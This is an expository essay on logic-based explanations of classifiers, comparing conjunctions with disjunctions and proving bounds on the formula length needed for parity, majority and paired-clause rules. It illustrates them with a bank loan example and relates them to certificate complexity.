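# Conjunctions and disjunctions as languages for explaining classifiers

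## Explanations written as logical formulas

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier, for example, approves or refuses loan applications. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people reasons for what classifiers do, and one branch of it writes those reasons as formulas of elementary logic. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) dates this branch to 2018 and 2019 and attributes its rise to a lack of rigour in the methods then in use, many of which score each feature of an input by its importance without guaranteeing that the scores match what the classifier does. A formula is true or false of every possible input, so one can check it against the classifier.

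Explaining a classifier with logical formulas requires choosing an explanation language, which is the set of formulas allowed as explanations. Many researchers allow "and" but not "or", on the grounds that people read "and" easily and that formulas with "or" can describe a classifier exactly but may become enormous.

### A loan rule with four features

In the simplest setting, each feature is 1 if the input has some property and 0 if it doesn't. With n such features there are 2^n possible inputs, and a two-class classifier labels each one 1 or 0. Numerical features can fit this scheme if you divide their range into intervals. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) do this for a decision tree that compares a flower's petal width with 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7, which turns the width into a feature with four possible states.

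Suppose a bank looks at four features of an applicant:

- a: the applicant has a steady income
- b: the applicant has no arrears
- c: the applicant has a guarantor
- d: the applicant can put down a deposit

The bank approves the loan exactly when

(a and b) or (c and d).

There are sixteen possible applicants. The bank approves seven and refuses nine.

A literal is a basic condition on the features, here a feature or its negation ("a", "not a"). A conjunction, or term, links literals with "and" and holds when all of them hold. A disjunction, or clause, links literals with "or" and holds when at least one of them does. An "or" of conjunctions is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), and an "and" of disjunctions is in conjunctive normal form (CNF). *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2016) calls these OR-of-ANDs and AND-of-ORs, respectively.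 A k-DNF is a DNF in which each conjunction has at most k literals.

The loan rule as written above is a 2-DNF with four literals. Multiplying it out, much as one would in algebra, gives the equivalent CNF:

(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d).

That formula describes the same classifier with twice as many literals, so the length of a description depends on both the language and the classifier. No single conjunction of these literals is equivalent to the rule. The bank approves an applicant who has a steady income and no arrears, but no guarantor or deposit. It also approves an applicant who has a guarantor and a deposit, but has arrears and no steady income. These two applicants differ on all four features, so any literal that holds for one fails for the other.

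### Explaining one decision

A local explanation explains a single decision. The standard kind in this literature is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Formally, for a classifier M and an input v, it is a set S of features such that M(x) = M(v) for every input x that agrees with v on S, and no proper subset of S has this property.

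The bank approves an applicant who has a steady income, no arrears and a guarantor, but no deposit. Any applicant with a steady income and no arrears satisfies the first half of the rule, so the approval stands whatever the other two features are. Neither feature is enough alone, because the bank refuses some applicants who have only one of the two and no deposit. The abductive explanation of this approval is therefore "a and b". It leaves out the guarantor because a guarantor helps only an applicant who also has a deposit.

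The bank refuses a second applicant, who has a steady income and a deposit but also has arrears and no guarantor. Fixing "arrears" and "no guarantor" guarantees the refusal, since each value blocks one of the two routes to approval. Both must be fixed, because if either could change, the applicant could be approved. The abductive explanation is therefore "not b and not c". It is a conjunction even though the rule contains an "or", because a refusal requires both routes to fail.

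These explanations have a second description. A sufficient condition for a class is one that guarantees the class whenever it holds, and a prime implicant is a sufficient conjunction from which one cannot drop any literal. The prime implicants for approval are "a and b" and "c and d". For refusal there are four:

- not a and not c
- not a and not d
- not b and not c
- not b and not d

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) note in *Interpretable DNFs* that the prime implicants for a class match the abductive explanations of decisions for that class one to one. Some authors therefore call abductive explanations "PI-explanations", while others call them "sufficient reasons". The paper also lists three forms for classifiers whose every decision has an abductive explanation of at most two features, and the loan rule has the first of these forms.

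One decision can have several abductive explanations. An applicant with all four assets gets the loan because of "a and b", and equally because of "c and d". Reporting only one of them is correct but incomplete. Darwiche and Ji instead use what they call the complete reason, a formula that covers every sufficient reason for the decision. For this applicant, the complete reason is the loan rule itself, "(a and b) or (c and d)".

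Their own example shows what the fuller formula adds. A university admits an applicant named Luna. She has applied before, her hometown is rich, she has worked, her grades are good and she passed the entrance exam. Her admission has four sufficient reasons, one of which is "passed the exam, good grades, rich hometown". Nothing in that conjunction marks one of its three parts as more important than the others. The complete reason is

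(exam or grades) and (exam or experience) and (rich hometown) and (not first-time or grades or experience).

The hometown is the only item in its clause, so none of Luna's other assets can replace it, and without it the university would have rejected her. Darwiche and Ji call the minimal disjunctions that follow from the complete reason necessary reasons, and show that they correspond to contrastive explanations, which identify changes that could reverse the decision. Disjunctions are therefore useful even for explaining a decision about one person.

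### Explaining the whole classifier

A global explanation concerns the classifier's behaviour on all inputs. A sufficient condition for approval may cover only some of the approvals. For example, "a and b" guarantees the loan but covers only four of the seven applicants who get it. A necessary condition is one that every input in the class satisfies, though inputs outside the class may satisfy it too. "a or c" is necessary for approval because all seven successful applicants have a steady income or a guarantor, but so do five of the unsuccessful ones. A formula that is both sufficient and necessary is satisfied by exactly the inputs in the class.

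*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, first circulated in January 2025) makes the most explicit case for conjunctions. It studies global necessary reasons, which are formulas that every input in a given class satisfies. These formulas can show a loan applicant which conditions every successful applicant meets, and a condition such as "is male" would show a regulator that the classifier approves only men.

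### The case for leaving out "or"

Calautti and colleagues let an explanation be any conjunction of equalities and inequalities. Each literal compares a feature with a fixed value ("a = 1") or with another feature ("a = b", "a ≠ b"). They defend this choice briefly in their third section, and the conference version, published that November, repeats the reasoning almost word for word.

They start from the premise that conjunctions are "widely deemed easy to interpret". They regard adding disjunctions as a natural extension, and grant that the richer language could characterise a classifier exactly. To do this, one can list every input that the classifier puts in the class, write for each a conjunction that fixes all its features, and join the conjunctions with "or". But they say such expressions are complex, for example "unavoidably exponentially large", which makes them hard for a user to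 understand and also causes computational difficulty.

For the loan rule, the construction yields seven conjunctions of four literals each, or 28 literals in all, although the rule can be described exactly with four literals. With thirty features instead of four, the list could contain more than a billion conjunctions. The construction proves that an exact formula always exists, but not that it ever has to be long. Proving that would require finding a classifier and showing that every formula equivalent to it, in the language in question, is long.

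The restriction to conjunctions also has a drawback. Under the loan rule, no informative condition of the kind Calautti and colleagues use is necessary for approval. No feature has the same value in all seven successful applicants. For any two features, some successful applicant has one and lacks the other, which rules out every equality between features, and the applicant who has every feature rules out every inequality. Only the empty condition remains, and all sixteen applicants satisfy it. Refusal has no informative necessary condition either, though conjunctions can still give sufficient conditions for this classifier.

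Their language can express some disjunctions, as they acknowledge. The literal "a = b" is true when both features are present or both are absent. In a sequel, *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026) give the example of a different bank that guarantees a loan whenever the applicant has stable employment and "existing debt" has the same value as "good credit history". They explain this second condition to the reader as a disjunction, in which the applicant has either no debt and a poor credit history or debt and a good one.

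Calautti and colleagues support the premise that conjunctions are easy to read by noting that most related work uses them. They cite no experiment on readers. Common practice is some evidence, since researchers who build explanation tools presumably have some sense of what people can follow, but it is weak because conjunctions are also convenient to define and compute.

Practice also varies. Their own survey of related work includes Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2017), who in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* learn classifiers that are an "or" of a few short conjunctions (a short DNF) and call them "interpretable to human experts". *CFIRE* (2025) presents a method that merges many local explanations into one DNF for each class. If researchers' use of a form shows that it is readable, then short DNFs are readable too.

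Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) still prefer conjunctions in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, which examines what would have to be different for a decision to change. In their example, a classifier outputs yes when (x1 and x2) or x3 holds. Only x1 is true in the input, so the output is no. The nearest inputs with the opposite output add x2 or add x3, so the full explanation is "x2 or x3". The paper notes that such explanations can be exponentially large, or even infinite when features have infinitely many values, and proposes a version that uses only conjunctions.

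### Length, computing time and human effort

The argument against "or" runs together at least three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

The first question is how many literals the shortest adequate formula needs in one language compared with another. Mathematical proofs answer this for the worst case, and counts on real data sets and on units inside neural networks indicate how often cases close to the worst occur. The answer depends heavily on what "adequate" means. A language with both "and" and "or" contains every conjunction, so allowing "or" can never lengthen the shortest formula that meets a given standard. Long formulas appear when the formula must also describe the classifier exactly, which someone who wants "or" may not need.

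The second claim concerns computing time, meaning the work it takes to find or check an explanation. The relevant evidence is proofs in complexity theory and running times. Calautti and colleagues prove how the difficulty varies with the type of classifier, but they keep the language of conjunctions fixed, so their theorems do not measure what "or" would add. Computing time also does not simply follow length. Given the full table of decisions, copying out the approved applicants is quick but produces a long explanation. Finding the shortest equivalent DNF produces a short one, but Ignatiev and colleagues point out that this minimisation problem is hard in the technical sense, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

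The third claim is about human effort, and only experiments with people can test it. Such experiments can measure how long readers take over a formula, how often they misapply it, or how easily they work out a rule from examples, and these measures may not agree. Researchers often use length as a stand-in for effort. Su and colleagues measure interpretability by sparsity, meaning how few conditions a rule contains. Ignatiev and colleagues call interpretability a subjective concept without a formal definition and treat it as succinctness. The number of literals may well track effort when one formula has four and another has four thousand, but it cannot test the premise that conjunctions are easier than disjunctions, because "a and b" and "a or b" have two literals each.

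Direct evidence on this third claim is scarce across the field. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched the literature with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers with keywords on explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting an evaluation with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported some form of human study.

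## Proofs about length: when an exact explanation must be exponentially long

Listing every input in a class, as Calautti and colleagues do, gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest exact formula, but no lower bound. The loan rule, for example, needs only two conjunctions, while the list has seven.

With a small change, the list needs at most 2^(n−1) conjunctions for any classifier, which is eight for four features. Each combination of values of the first n − 1 features belongs to two inputs, which differ only in the last feature. If both are in the class, one conjunction that leaves out the last feature covers them. If only one is, a conjunction of all n of its feature values covers it. If neither is, no conjunction is needed.

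Most classifiers with four features need well under eight conjunctions. There are 65,536 ways to sort the sixteen inputs into two classes, and Wolfram Science's *[Boolean] formula sizes* gives the number of conjunctions they need. The loan rule is one of 1,804 that need exactly two. The largest group, 28,904, needs four, and only 26 need eight.

For several simple classifiers, however, there are proofs that rule out every short formula at once.

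### Parity

A parity classifier puts an input in the class when an odd number of its features are present. Changing any one feature therefore changes the classification, just as flipping any one switch turns a hallway light on or off when there is a switch at each door.

Suppose a DNF describes parity exactly, and one of its conjunctions leaves out some feature. Take an input for which that conjunction holds and flip the missing feature. The conjunction still holds, so the DNF wrongly keeps the input in the class, even though the number of present features has gone from odd to even. So every conjunction must mention all n features, and therefore holds for only one input. Since 2^(n−1) inputs have an odd number of features, the DNF needs 2^(n−1) conjunctions of n literals each.

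With 20 features, that is 524,288 conjunctions and more than ten million literals. Course notes from the Indian Institute of Science give this proof. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit the result to Lupanov (1961) and add that parity is the worst case, because no function of n features needs more than 2^(n−1) conjunctions and parity needs exactly that many.

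A CNF for parity also needs 2^(n−1) clauses. Negating a CNF turns each clause into a conjunction and the whole formula into a DNF for the opposite class, which here contains the inputs with an even number of features. By the same argument, that DNF needs 2^(n−1) conjunctions.

So a DNF for parity is "unavoidably exponentially large", but that is a poor reason to prefer single conjunctions, since no single conjunction of any length can describe parity. Even explaining one of parity's decisions takes a long conjunction. Cooper and colleagues point out that the only abductive explanation of any such decision contains all n features. The DNF is long because parity has no short sufficient conditions, and explanations that use only "and" have the same problem.

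### Paired clauses

Now suppose a bank has m requirements, and an applicant can meet each of them with either of two documents. The bank approves the loan when

(x1 or y1) and (x2 or y2) and ... and (xm or ym).

This CNF has m clauses and 2m literals. Multiplying it out gives a DNF with 2^m conjunctions, one for each way of choosing one document from each pair.

No shorter DNF exists. The bank approves all 2^m applicants who submit exactly one document from each pair. Suppose a single conjunction held for two of them. For some pair, one applicant submitted only x and the other only y. The conjunction can contain no literal about either document, because any such literal would fail for one of the two applicants. It would then also hold for an applicant who submits neither, whom the bank refuses. Each of the 2^m applicants therefore needs a separate conjunction. With ten requirements, the CNF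 has 20 literals and the shortest DNF has 1,024 conjunctions of ten literals.

A short DNF can also require an exponentially long CNF. The rule "(x1 and y1) or ... or (xm and ym)" has m conjunctions in DNF but needs 2^m clauses in CNF. The loan rule is the case m = 2, so its CNF has four clauses. Darwiche and Marquis compare a dozen logical languages by succinctness in *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) and conclude that neither DNF nor CNF is at least as succinct as the other.

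Cooper and colleagues use a variant with k clauses of k different literals each. It needs k^k conjunctions, or 256 when k is 4. This is the most any classifier can need if each of its decisions has an explanation of at most k features.

For the bank with paired documents, the exponential length comes from requiring DNF, so anyone free to choose between the two forms can avoid it. The short formula needs "or". Each of its clauses is also a necessary condition for approval on its own, so a rejected applicant can learn from "x3 or y3" exactly what was missing. As with the loan rule, the conjunctions that Calautti and colleagues allow cannot express any informative necessary condition here.

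### Majority

Some classifiers less contrived than parity are also long in both forms. Suppose a bank looks at eleven favourable features and approves anyone who has at least six. This is the majority function. It is also a simple linear classifier, which gives every feature a weight of 1, adds up the weights of those present, and approves when the total is at least 6.

There are 462 possible applicants with exactly six of the eleven features. A conjunction that holds for one of them must require all six of that applicant's features. If it left one out, it would also hold for an applicant with only the other five, and the bank refuses that applicant. A conjunction that requires all six holds for none of the other 461 applicants. The DNF therefore needs at least 462 conjunctions, and 462 are enough, because it can use one for each combination of six features. The bank refuses applicants who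 lack at least six features, so the same argument shows that a CNF needs 462 clauses.

Majority is monotone, meaning that gaining a feature can never turn an approval into a refusal. Blais and Tan cite Quine's 1954 theorem that no monotone function needs more conjunctions than majority. Majority needs 352,716 conjunctions with 21 features, and the number grows like 2^n divided by the square root of n, where n is the number of features. Blais, Håstad and colleagues (2013), in *On DNF approximators for monotone Boolean functions*, note that almost all monotone functions need a DNF of about that order.

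Majority is a more serious case against "and" and "or" than parity, since scoring rules that add up points are common in lending and medicine. Explanations of majority are long because the language has only "and" and "or". A person can say "at least six of these eleven", and a language that includes thresholds can be just as brief.

### Most functions

One can also show that long formulas are the rule among all mathematically possible classifiers. The proof only requires counting.

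In a conjunction, each feature can appear as present, appear as absent, or not appear, so there are 3^n different conjunctions of n features. A DNF with s conjunctions is a selection of s of these, which gives at most 3^(ns) such formulas. *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* (2017) uses the same count for CNFs. The number of functions to describe is 2^(2^n), because each of the 2^n inputs can get either label. Every function needs its own formula, so s conjunctions can be enough for all functions only if

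3^(ns) ≥ 2^(2^n), which means s ≥ 2^n / (n log₂ 3) ≈ 2^n / (1.58n).

For functions of 20 features, the bound is about 33,000 conjunctions. Fewer than one in 2^2,500 of these functions can be written as a DNF with at most 33,000 conjunctions. The typical length is greater than this bound. Blais and Tan cite a 1983 theorem of Korshunov and Kuznetsov that a random function of n features needs about 2^n / (log n · log log n) conjunctions, times a constant between 1 and 1.55.

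"Most functions", however, means most of the possible ways to label the inputs, as if by tossing a coin for each one. Specifying such a function of 30 features takes 2^30 bits, or about a billion. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters takes only 32 million bits, so all networks of that size and a given design can compute at most 2^32,000,000 of the 2^1,073,741,824 possible functions. *Lecture 3* of a University of Washington course on circuits states that every function of n features has a circuit with on the order of 2^n/n gates, and shows by counting that some functions need that many. Most do, so any classifier that runs on a much smaller circuit is an unusual function.

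An unusual function can still need a long DNF. Nineteen two-input gates are enough to compute the parity of 20 features, yet no function of 20 features needs a longer DNF. The counting argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a classifier trained on loan records needs a long DNF or that it has a short one, and only measurements can settle the question.

Conjunctions that explain single decisions of a random function must also be long. Blais and Tan note that in any DNF for a random function every conjunction has at least n − log₂(3n) literals, which is about 14 when n is 20. A local explanation of such a function would therefore have to repeat most of the input. If a trained classifier's decisions have short abductive explanations, that is evidence that the classifier is far from random.

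### One decision with very many explanations

Exponential growth occurs even when explaining a single decision. Suppose an applicant submits all 2m documents to the bank that requires at least one from each of m pairs. Any choice of one document from each pair guarantees approval, and no smaller set does, so the decision has 2^m abductive explanations.

This follows from a general relationship that Huang, Izza and colleagues describe in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*. The abductive explanations of a decision are the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The applicant's approval has only m contrastive explanations, which are the pairs of documents whose removal would reverse it. There are 2^m ways to choose one feature from each pair, so a few small contrastive explanations can generate a huge number of abductive ones.

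Any one of these explanations is short, and a bank could report just one, but a single explanation can hide whether the decision was biased. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as where an applicant comes from, could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. In their example, a university admits Robin, a first-time applicant who passed the entrance exam and has good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. The admission has five sufficient reasons, three of which include the hometown. Someone who sees only "good grades, work experience and rich hometown" might well conclude that the decision was biased, but it wasn't, because the other two reasons leave out the hometown.

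The complete reason, which Darwiche and Hirth introduced, avoids this by joining all the sufficient reasons with "or". Its literals all describe the same input, so no feature appears both as present and as absent. In such a formula every prime implicant is essential, meaning that no equivalent DNF can omit it. A complete reason written as a DNF therefore has at least as many conjunctions as the decision has abductive explanations, which is 2^m for the applicant with all the documents.

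Even a small decision tree can have exponentially many abductive explanations for a single decision. A decision tree asks about one feature at a time, and the answers determine the next question and eventually the input's class. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) construct a tree with n features and 2n + 1 nodes, and consider an input that has every feature. The complete reason for its classification consists of (n − 1)/2 clauses of two literals each and one extra literal. Each abductive explanation contains the extra literal and one literal from each clause, so there are 2^((n−1)/2) explanations, all equally short. (The proposition as printed has 2^√(n−1), but its proof gives the larger figure.) With 21 features, a tree of 43 nodes produces 1,024 explanations of eleven literals each.

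Trees with more branches can be worse. Suppose every question in a tree concerns a different feature, and both branches below each question would give the input the same class. An abductive explanation can then either fix the answer to the first question and explain the branch that the input takes, or leave that answer open and explain both branches. If each branch has N explanations, the whole tree has N² + N. As the depth of the tree grows from one question to six, the number of explanations goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442.

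Trees learned from data reach similar numbers. Audemard and colleagues trained trees on 90 data sets and counted the abductive explanations of sampled decisions. The median was 16 for COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, and 459,258,918,095,775 for a set of loan records. The researchers set no limit on depth, so the trees were large, averaging 2,610 nodes for the loan records. They also chose the dozen data sets they report in detail from among the largest. Smaller trees would probably have fewer explanations.

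The same loan decisions had a median of 157 contrastive explanations, with a median size of three features. Since each contrastive explanation corresponds to a clause of the complete reason, a typical complete reason for these decisions would take hundreds of trillions of conjunctions as a DNF, but about 157 short clauses as a CNF. Audemard and colleagues prove that the complete reason for any decision tree's decision can be written as a CNF of manageable length, with no more clauses than the tree has leaves of the opposite class. The CNF can be built by negating the path to each of those leaves, deleting the literals that don't match the input, and dropping any clause that contains another.

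### Formulas that may be wrong on some inputs

All these lower bounds assume the formula agrees with the classifier on every input. If a few errors are acceptable, some of the bounds drop sharply and others hardly change. In this line of work, a DNF approximates a classifier with error ε if the two disagree on at most a fraction ε of the 2^n possible inputs.

Majority needs a much smaller DNF when some error is allowed. O'Donnell and Wimmer proved in *Approximation by DNF* (2007) that, for any fixed error below one half, a DNF of size 2^O(√n) can approximate majority on n features, and that this size is optimal up to the constant in the exponent. Quadrupling the number of features therefore only doubles the exponent, whereas it roughly quadruples the exponent for an exact DNF.

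Much of the saving depends on allowing errors in both directions. An explanation made of guaranteed sufficient conditions may miss some approvals but must never include a refusal. Blais and colleagues prove that under this restriction, a DNF for majority with at most 10% error still needs 2^(n−O(√n log n)) conjunctions, not far below the exact figure. When n is odd, majority approves half of all inputs, so a 10% error allows the DNF to miss up to a fifth of the approvals. They also prove that every monotone function has such a DNF with 2^(n−Ω(√n)) conjunctions, so allowing omissions saves something even for the monotone functions that need the longest exact DNFs.

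Other monotone functions need long DNFs even when errors in both directions are allowed. O'Donnell and Wimmer constructed one for which any DNF with 1% error needs 2^Ω(n/log n) conjunctions.

Parity falls between these cases. Blais and Tan show how to approximate parity on n features, with error ε, using 2^((1−2ε)n) conjunctions. For an error of one quarter on 20 features, split the features into two groups of ten and accept an input if either group has an even number of features present. Stating that a group is even takes 512 conjunctions, so the whole DNF has 1,024 instead of 524,288. When the total is odd, exactly one group is even, and the formula correctly accepts. When the total is even, the formula correctly rejects if both groups are odd but wrongly accepts if both are even, which happens for a quarter of all inputs. Reducing the error to one eighth raises the size to 32,768. Blais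 and Tan prove that no DNF can do much better, so the length remains exponential for any fixed error below one half.

For most functions, tolerating errors shortens the formula only a little. Blais and Tan prove that almost every function still needs on the order of 2^n/n conjunctions at any fixed error below one half. In the counting argument, one formula can now serve for every function close to it, but with an error of 1% only about 2^(0.08 · 2^n) functions are that close. This lowers the bound by about 8%, from about 33,000 conjunctions to 30,400 when there are 20 features. Blais and Tan also prove that every function has an approximate DNF with at most on the order of 2^n/log n conjunctions. Parity, the hardest function to describe exactly, is thus exponentially easier to approximate than almost all others.

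These results apply to explanations only to the extent that every possible input counts equally. A conjunction of w literals holds for a share 2^(−w) of all inputs, so deleting long conjunctions changes the labels of very few inputs. For example, removing every conjunction with 17 or more literals from a DNF with 1,000 conjunctions changes the label of fewer than 1% of the possible inputs. But real applicants are not spread evenly over the possible inputs, and if most of them satisfy one of the deleted conjunctions, the shortened formula will be wrong about most of the bank's actual decisions.

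## Proofs that short explanations of every decision give a short formula

Parity, majority and the bank with paired documents all need long DNFs, and each also makes some decisions that no short conjunction can explain. Cooper and colleagues prove that the first property implies the second. If every decision of a classifier has a short explanation, the classifier has an exact DNF whose length depends only on the size of those explanations, not on the number of features.

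### Short explanations for both classes

Under their definition, a classifier is interpretable at level k if every possible input, whether refused or approved, has at least one abductive explanation with at most k features. An input may also have longer abductive explanations.

The loan rule is interpretable at level 2, since all six of its prime implicants have two literals. It is not interpretable at level 1 because no single feature settles any decision.

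A classifier meets the definition exactly when both of its classes have k-DNFs. If approval has a k-DNF, every approved applicant satisfies one of its conjunctions, and the literals in that conjunction, at most k of them, guarantee the approval. Dropping literals until the guarantee needs all that remain leaves an abductive explanation. Conversely, if every approval has an abductive explanation of at most k features, we can write each explanation as a conjunction and join them all with "or". Every approved applicant satisfies the resulting formula and no refused applicant does, so it is a k-DNF for approval. Both arguments also work for refusals.

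Short abductive explanations also guarantee short contrastive ones. If at most k features explain an approval, the bank must approve any refused applicant who acquires those feature values, so changing at most k features can always reverse a refusal. The converse fails for parity, where changing one feature reverses any decision but an abductive explanation must include all n.

### Why k^k conjunctions are enough

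Thirty features give 32,480 different conjunctions of exactly three literals, so a 3-DNF could be very long. Cooper and colleagues show that a classifier interpretable at level 3 never needs more than 27 of them. In general, a classifier interpretable at level k needs at most k^k conjunctions.

Every explanation of an approval shares at least one feature with every explanation of a refusal. The proof starts from this fact, which *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) also relies on. The two explanations must contradict each other on a shared feature, with one requiring it to be present and the other requiring it to be absent. Otherwise some applicant could satisfy both explanations, and the bank would have to approve and refuse the same person.

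Let N be the number of refusal explanations with at most k features, which is 4 for the loan rule. Pick any approval explanation with at most k features, say "a and b". Every refusal explanation contradicts it in at least one feature, so each of the four contains "not a" or "not b". Since at most k literals can contradict the approval explanation, at least one of them appears in at least N/k of the refusal explanations. Here "not a" appears in two of the four.

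Next, we keep only the refusal explanations that contain "not a" and pick an approval explanation compatible with "not a", which for the loan rule is "c and d". Each remaining refusal explanation must contradict this one too, and "not a" doesn't, so some second literal appears in at least a fraction 1/k of them. For the loan rule, "not c" appears in one of the two. After j rounds, some j literals occur together in at least N/k^j refusal explanations.

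The rounds can end in two ways. If all k rounds run, they collect k literals, the most an explanation of this size can contain, so only one explanation contains them all. The rounds stop earlier if no approval explanation is compatible with the literals collected so far. Those literals then guarantee refusal by themselves, and since abductive explanations contain no superfluous literals, only one explanation can contain them all. In both cases N/k^k is at most 1, so N is at most k^k.

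The same argument bounds the approvals, so 2k^k explanations are enough to cover every decision the classifier could make. For k = 3, that is 54 explanations. For k = 2, it is 8, slightly more than necessary. The loan rule needs six, two for approvals and four for refusals, and no classifier at level 2 needs more than six, as can be shown by working through the three forms that Cooper and colleagues list for this level.

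The counting step is much older than its use here. Frankl, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The maximum size of intersecting k-graphs with covering number k*, trace the k^k bound to work by Erdős and Lovász on families of k-element sets in which every two sets overlap and no set of fewer than k elements meets them all. The bound is not exact for that problem. When k is 3, the bound is 27, but the largest such family has 10 sets.

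For classifiers, k^k is exact. Refusals under the loan rule need four conjunctions, which is 2². For k = 3, suppose a bank offers three routes to approval, each with three conditions, and no condition appears in two routes. Approval takes three conjunctions. A refused applicant has failed at least one condition on every route, and there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to choose one condition from each. Any DNF for refusal needs a separate conjunction for each of these choices, for the same reason that the bank with paired documents needs one for each choice of documents.

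The theorem also limits how many features can matter, since k^k conjunctions of k literals can mention at most k^(k+1) features. Wellens (2020), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, proves a tighter limit of ½ · 4^k features, which is 32 for k = 3. A classifier whose decisions depend on 100 features must therefore make at least one decision that takes four or more of them to explain.

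A short DNF also guarantees short explanations. Any conjunction that the input satisfies explains an approval, and one failed literal from each conjunction explains a refusal. So if a DNF has at most k conjunctions of at most k literals each, the classifier is interpretable at level k.

### What a long formula implies about single decisions

The theorem implies that if the shortest exact DNF for either class has more than k^k conjunctions, some decision has no explanation of k features or fewer. The length comes from the classifier, and a bank can't avoid it by leaving out "or" and giving each applicant a separate conjunction, because at least one applicant would still get a long one.

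The table applies this to classifiers from the previous section and to the bank with three routes.

| Classifier | Conjunctions in the shortest exact DNF | Features some decision must need, by the theorem | Features the hardest decision actually needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes of three conditions (refusals) | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| Ten pairs of documents (approvals) | 1,024 | 5 | 10 |
| Majority of 21 features | 352,716 | 7 | 11 |
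| Parity of 20 features | 524,288 | 7 | 20 |

The guarantee is weak for large formulas, because k^k grows so fast. If a DNF needs a million conjunctions, the theorem guarantees only that some decision needs at least eight features. A local explanation with eight literals is still much shorter than a million conjunctions, and more useful to someone who wants to know about one decision. The theorem does rule out the combination that the argument against "or" seems to assume, in which the exact formula is enormous and yet two or three conditions explain every decision.

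The decision that needs a long explanation may also be rare. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has at least one of twenty assets. One feature is enough to explain any approval, but explaining a refusal takes all twenty, because the bank refuses only an applicant who has none of the assets. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible applicants is refused, but that applicant makes the classifier interpretable only at level 20.

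The theorem applies only to conjunctions that guarantee a decision. The global necessary reasons that Calautti and colleagues study don't have to guarantee one, so they can be short for any classifier. For example, "has a steady income" may be necessary for a loan even if the full rule is very complicated.

### Why both classes must have short explanations

The definition would be much weaker if it covered approvals only. Suppose a bank approves an applicant who has both documents from at least one of m pairs:

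(x1 and y1) or (x2 and y2) or ... or (xm and ym).

Two features are enough to explain any approval, however large m is. But the DNF needs m conjunctions, so short explanations of approvals alone don't limit its length. Refusals can need much longer explanations. Completing any one pair would bring approval, so an explanation of why an applicant with no documents was refused must include a missing document from every pair. With 50 pairs, that explanation needs 50 features.

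Swapping "and" with "or" swaps the two classes. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026) describe the general case, known as Tribes, in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*. An input must have at least one feature from every block to be accepted, so explaining an acceptance takes one feature from each block. A single empty block is enough to explain a rejection. The bank that requires one document from each pair is the version with blocks of two.

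Short explanations are needed for both classes only because the formula has to be exact. Lovett, Wu and Zhang (2019) prove in *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions* that short explanations for one class are enough if the formula may be wrong on a small fixed share of all possible inputs. One can delete conjunctions from any k-DNF until the number left is below a bound that depends only on k and the permitted error. For the "or" of pairs, keeping 17 pairs is enough for an error below 1%, whether the original has 50 pairs or 50,000. The shortened formula can be wrong only on applicants who complete none of the 17 pairs, and they make up (3/4)^17, or about 0.8%, of the possible inputs, again counting every input equally.

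### Certificate complexity and decision trees

Theoretical computer scientists call the smallest k at which a classifier is interpretable its certificate complexity. A certificate is a set of an input's feature values that guarantees the decision, so an abductive explanation is a certificate with no unnecessary values. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines the certificate complexity of a function f at an input x, written C(f, x), as the size of the smallest certificate for x, and the certificate complexity of f, written C(f), as the largest C(f, x) over all inputs. The paper describes certificates as perhaps the simplest kind of explanation for a single output. Certificate complexity is 2 for the loan rule, n for parity of n features, and m for the "or" of m pairs (for m of at least 2). Cooper and colleagues remark that researchers have long studied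 certificate complexity but seem to know little about the structure of functions for which it is a small constant.

Decision trees of limited depth are the familiar example. In a tree of depth k, any input reaches its class after at most k questions, and the answers guarantee that class whatever the other features are. This holds for both classes, so the tree is interpretable at level k. According to Cooper and colleagues, trees of small bounded depth are the only commonly used models with this property. Linear classifiers, random forests, decision lists and neural networks may need explanations whose size grows in proportion to the number of features.

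Not every classifier interpretable at level k fits into a tree of depth k. Any tree for the loan rule needs depth 4, although two features explain every decision. To see why, suppose the applicant has whichever feature of each pair the tree asks about first. After three questions, the tree has asked about both features of one pair and one feature of the other. If the applicant lacks the second feature of the fully asked pair, that pair can't qualify them for the loan, so the decision depends on the fourth question.

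The majority function has the same gap. With 2k − 1 features, any k that are present guarantee approval and any k that are absent guarantee refusal, so majority is interpretable at level k. But if the answers alternate between present and absent, neither count reaches k until the last question, so the tree needs depth 2k − 1. With eleven features, for example, six are enough to explain any decision, but some inputs take all eleven questions.

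The gap is limited. *Quadratically Tight Relations for Randomized Query Complexity* (2017) describes a procedure, found independently several times, that needs at most k² questions. Each round picks an approval explanation that is still possible given the answers so far and asks about all its features. If the applicant has the required values, the procedure approves. Otherwise, the round has covered at least one more feature of every refusal explanation that is still possible, because each shares a feature with the approval explanation. After k rounds, no features of these refusal explanations are left to ask about. Each round takes at most k questions, so the total is at most k². For the loan rule this gives 4, exactly the depth the rule needs.

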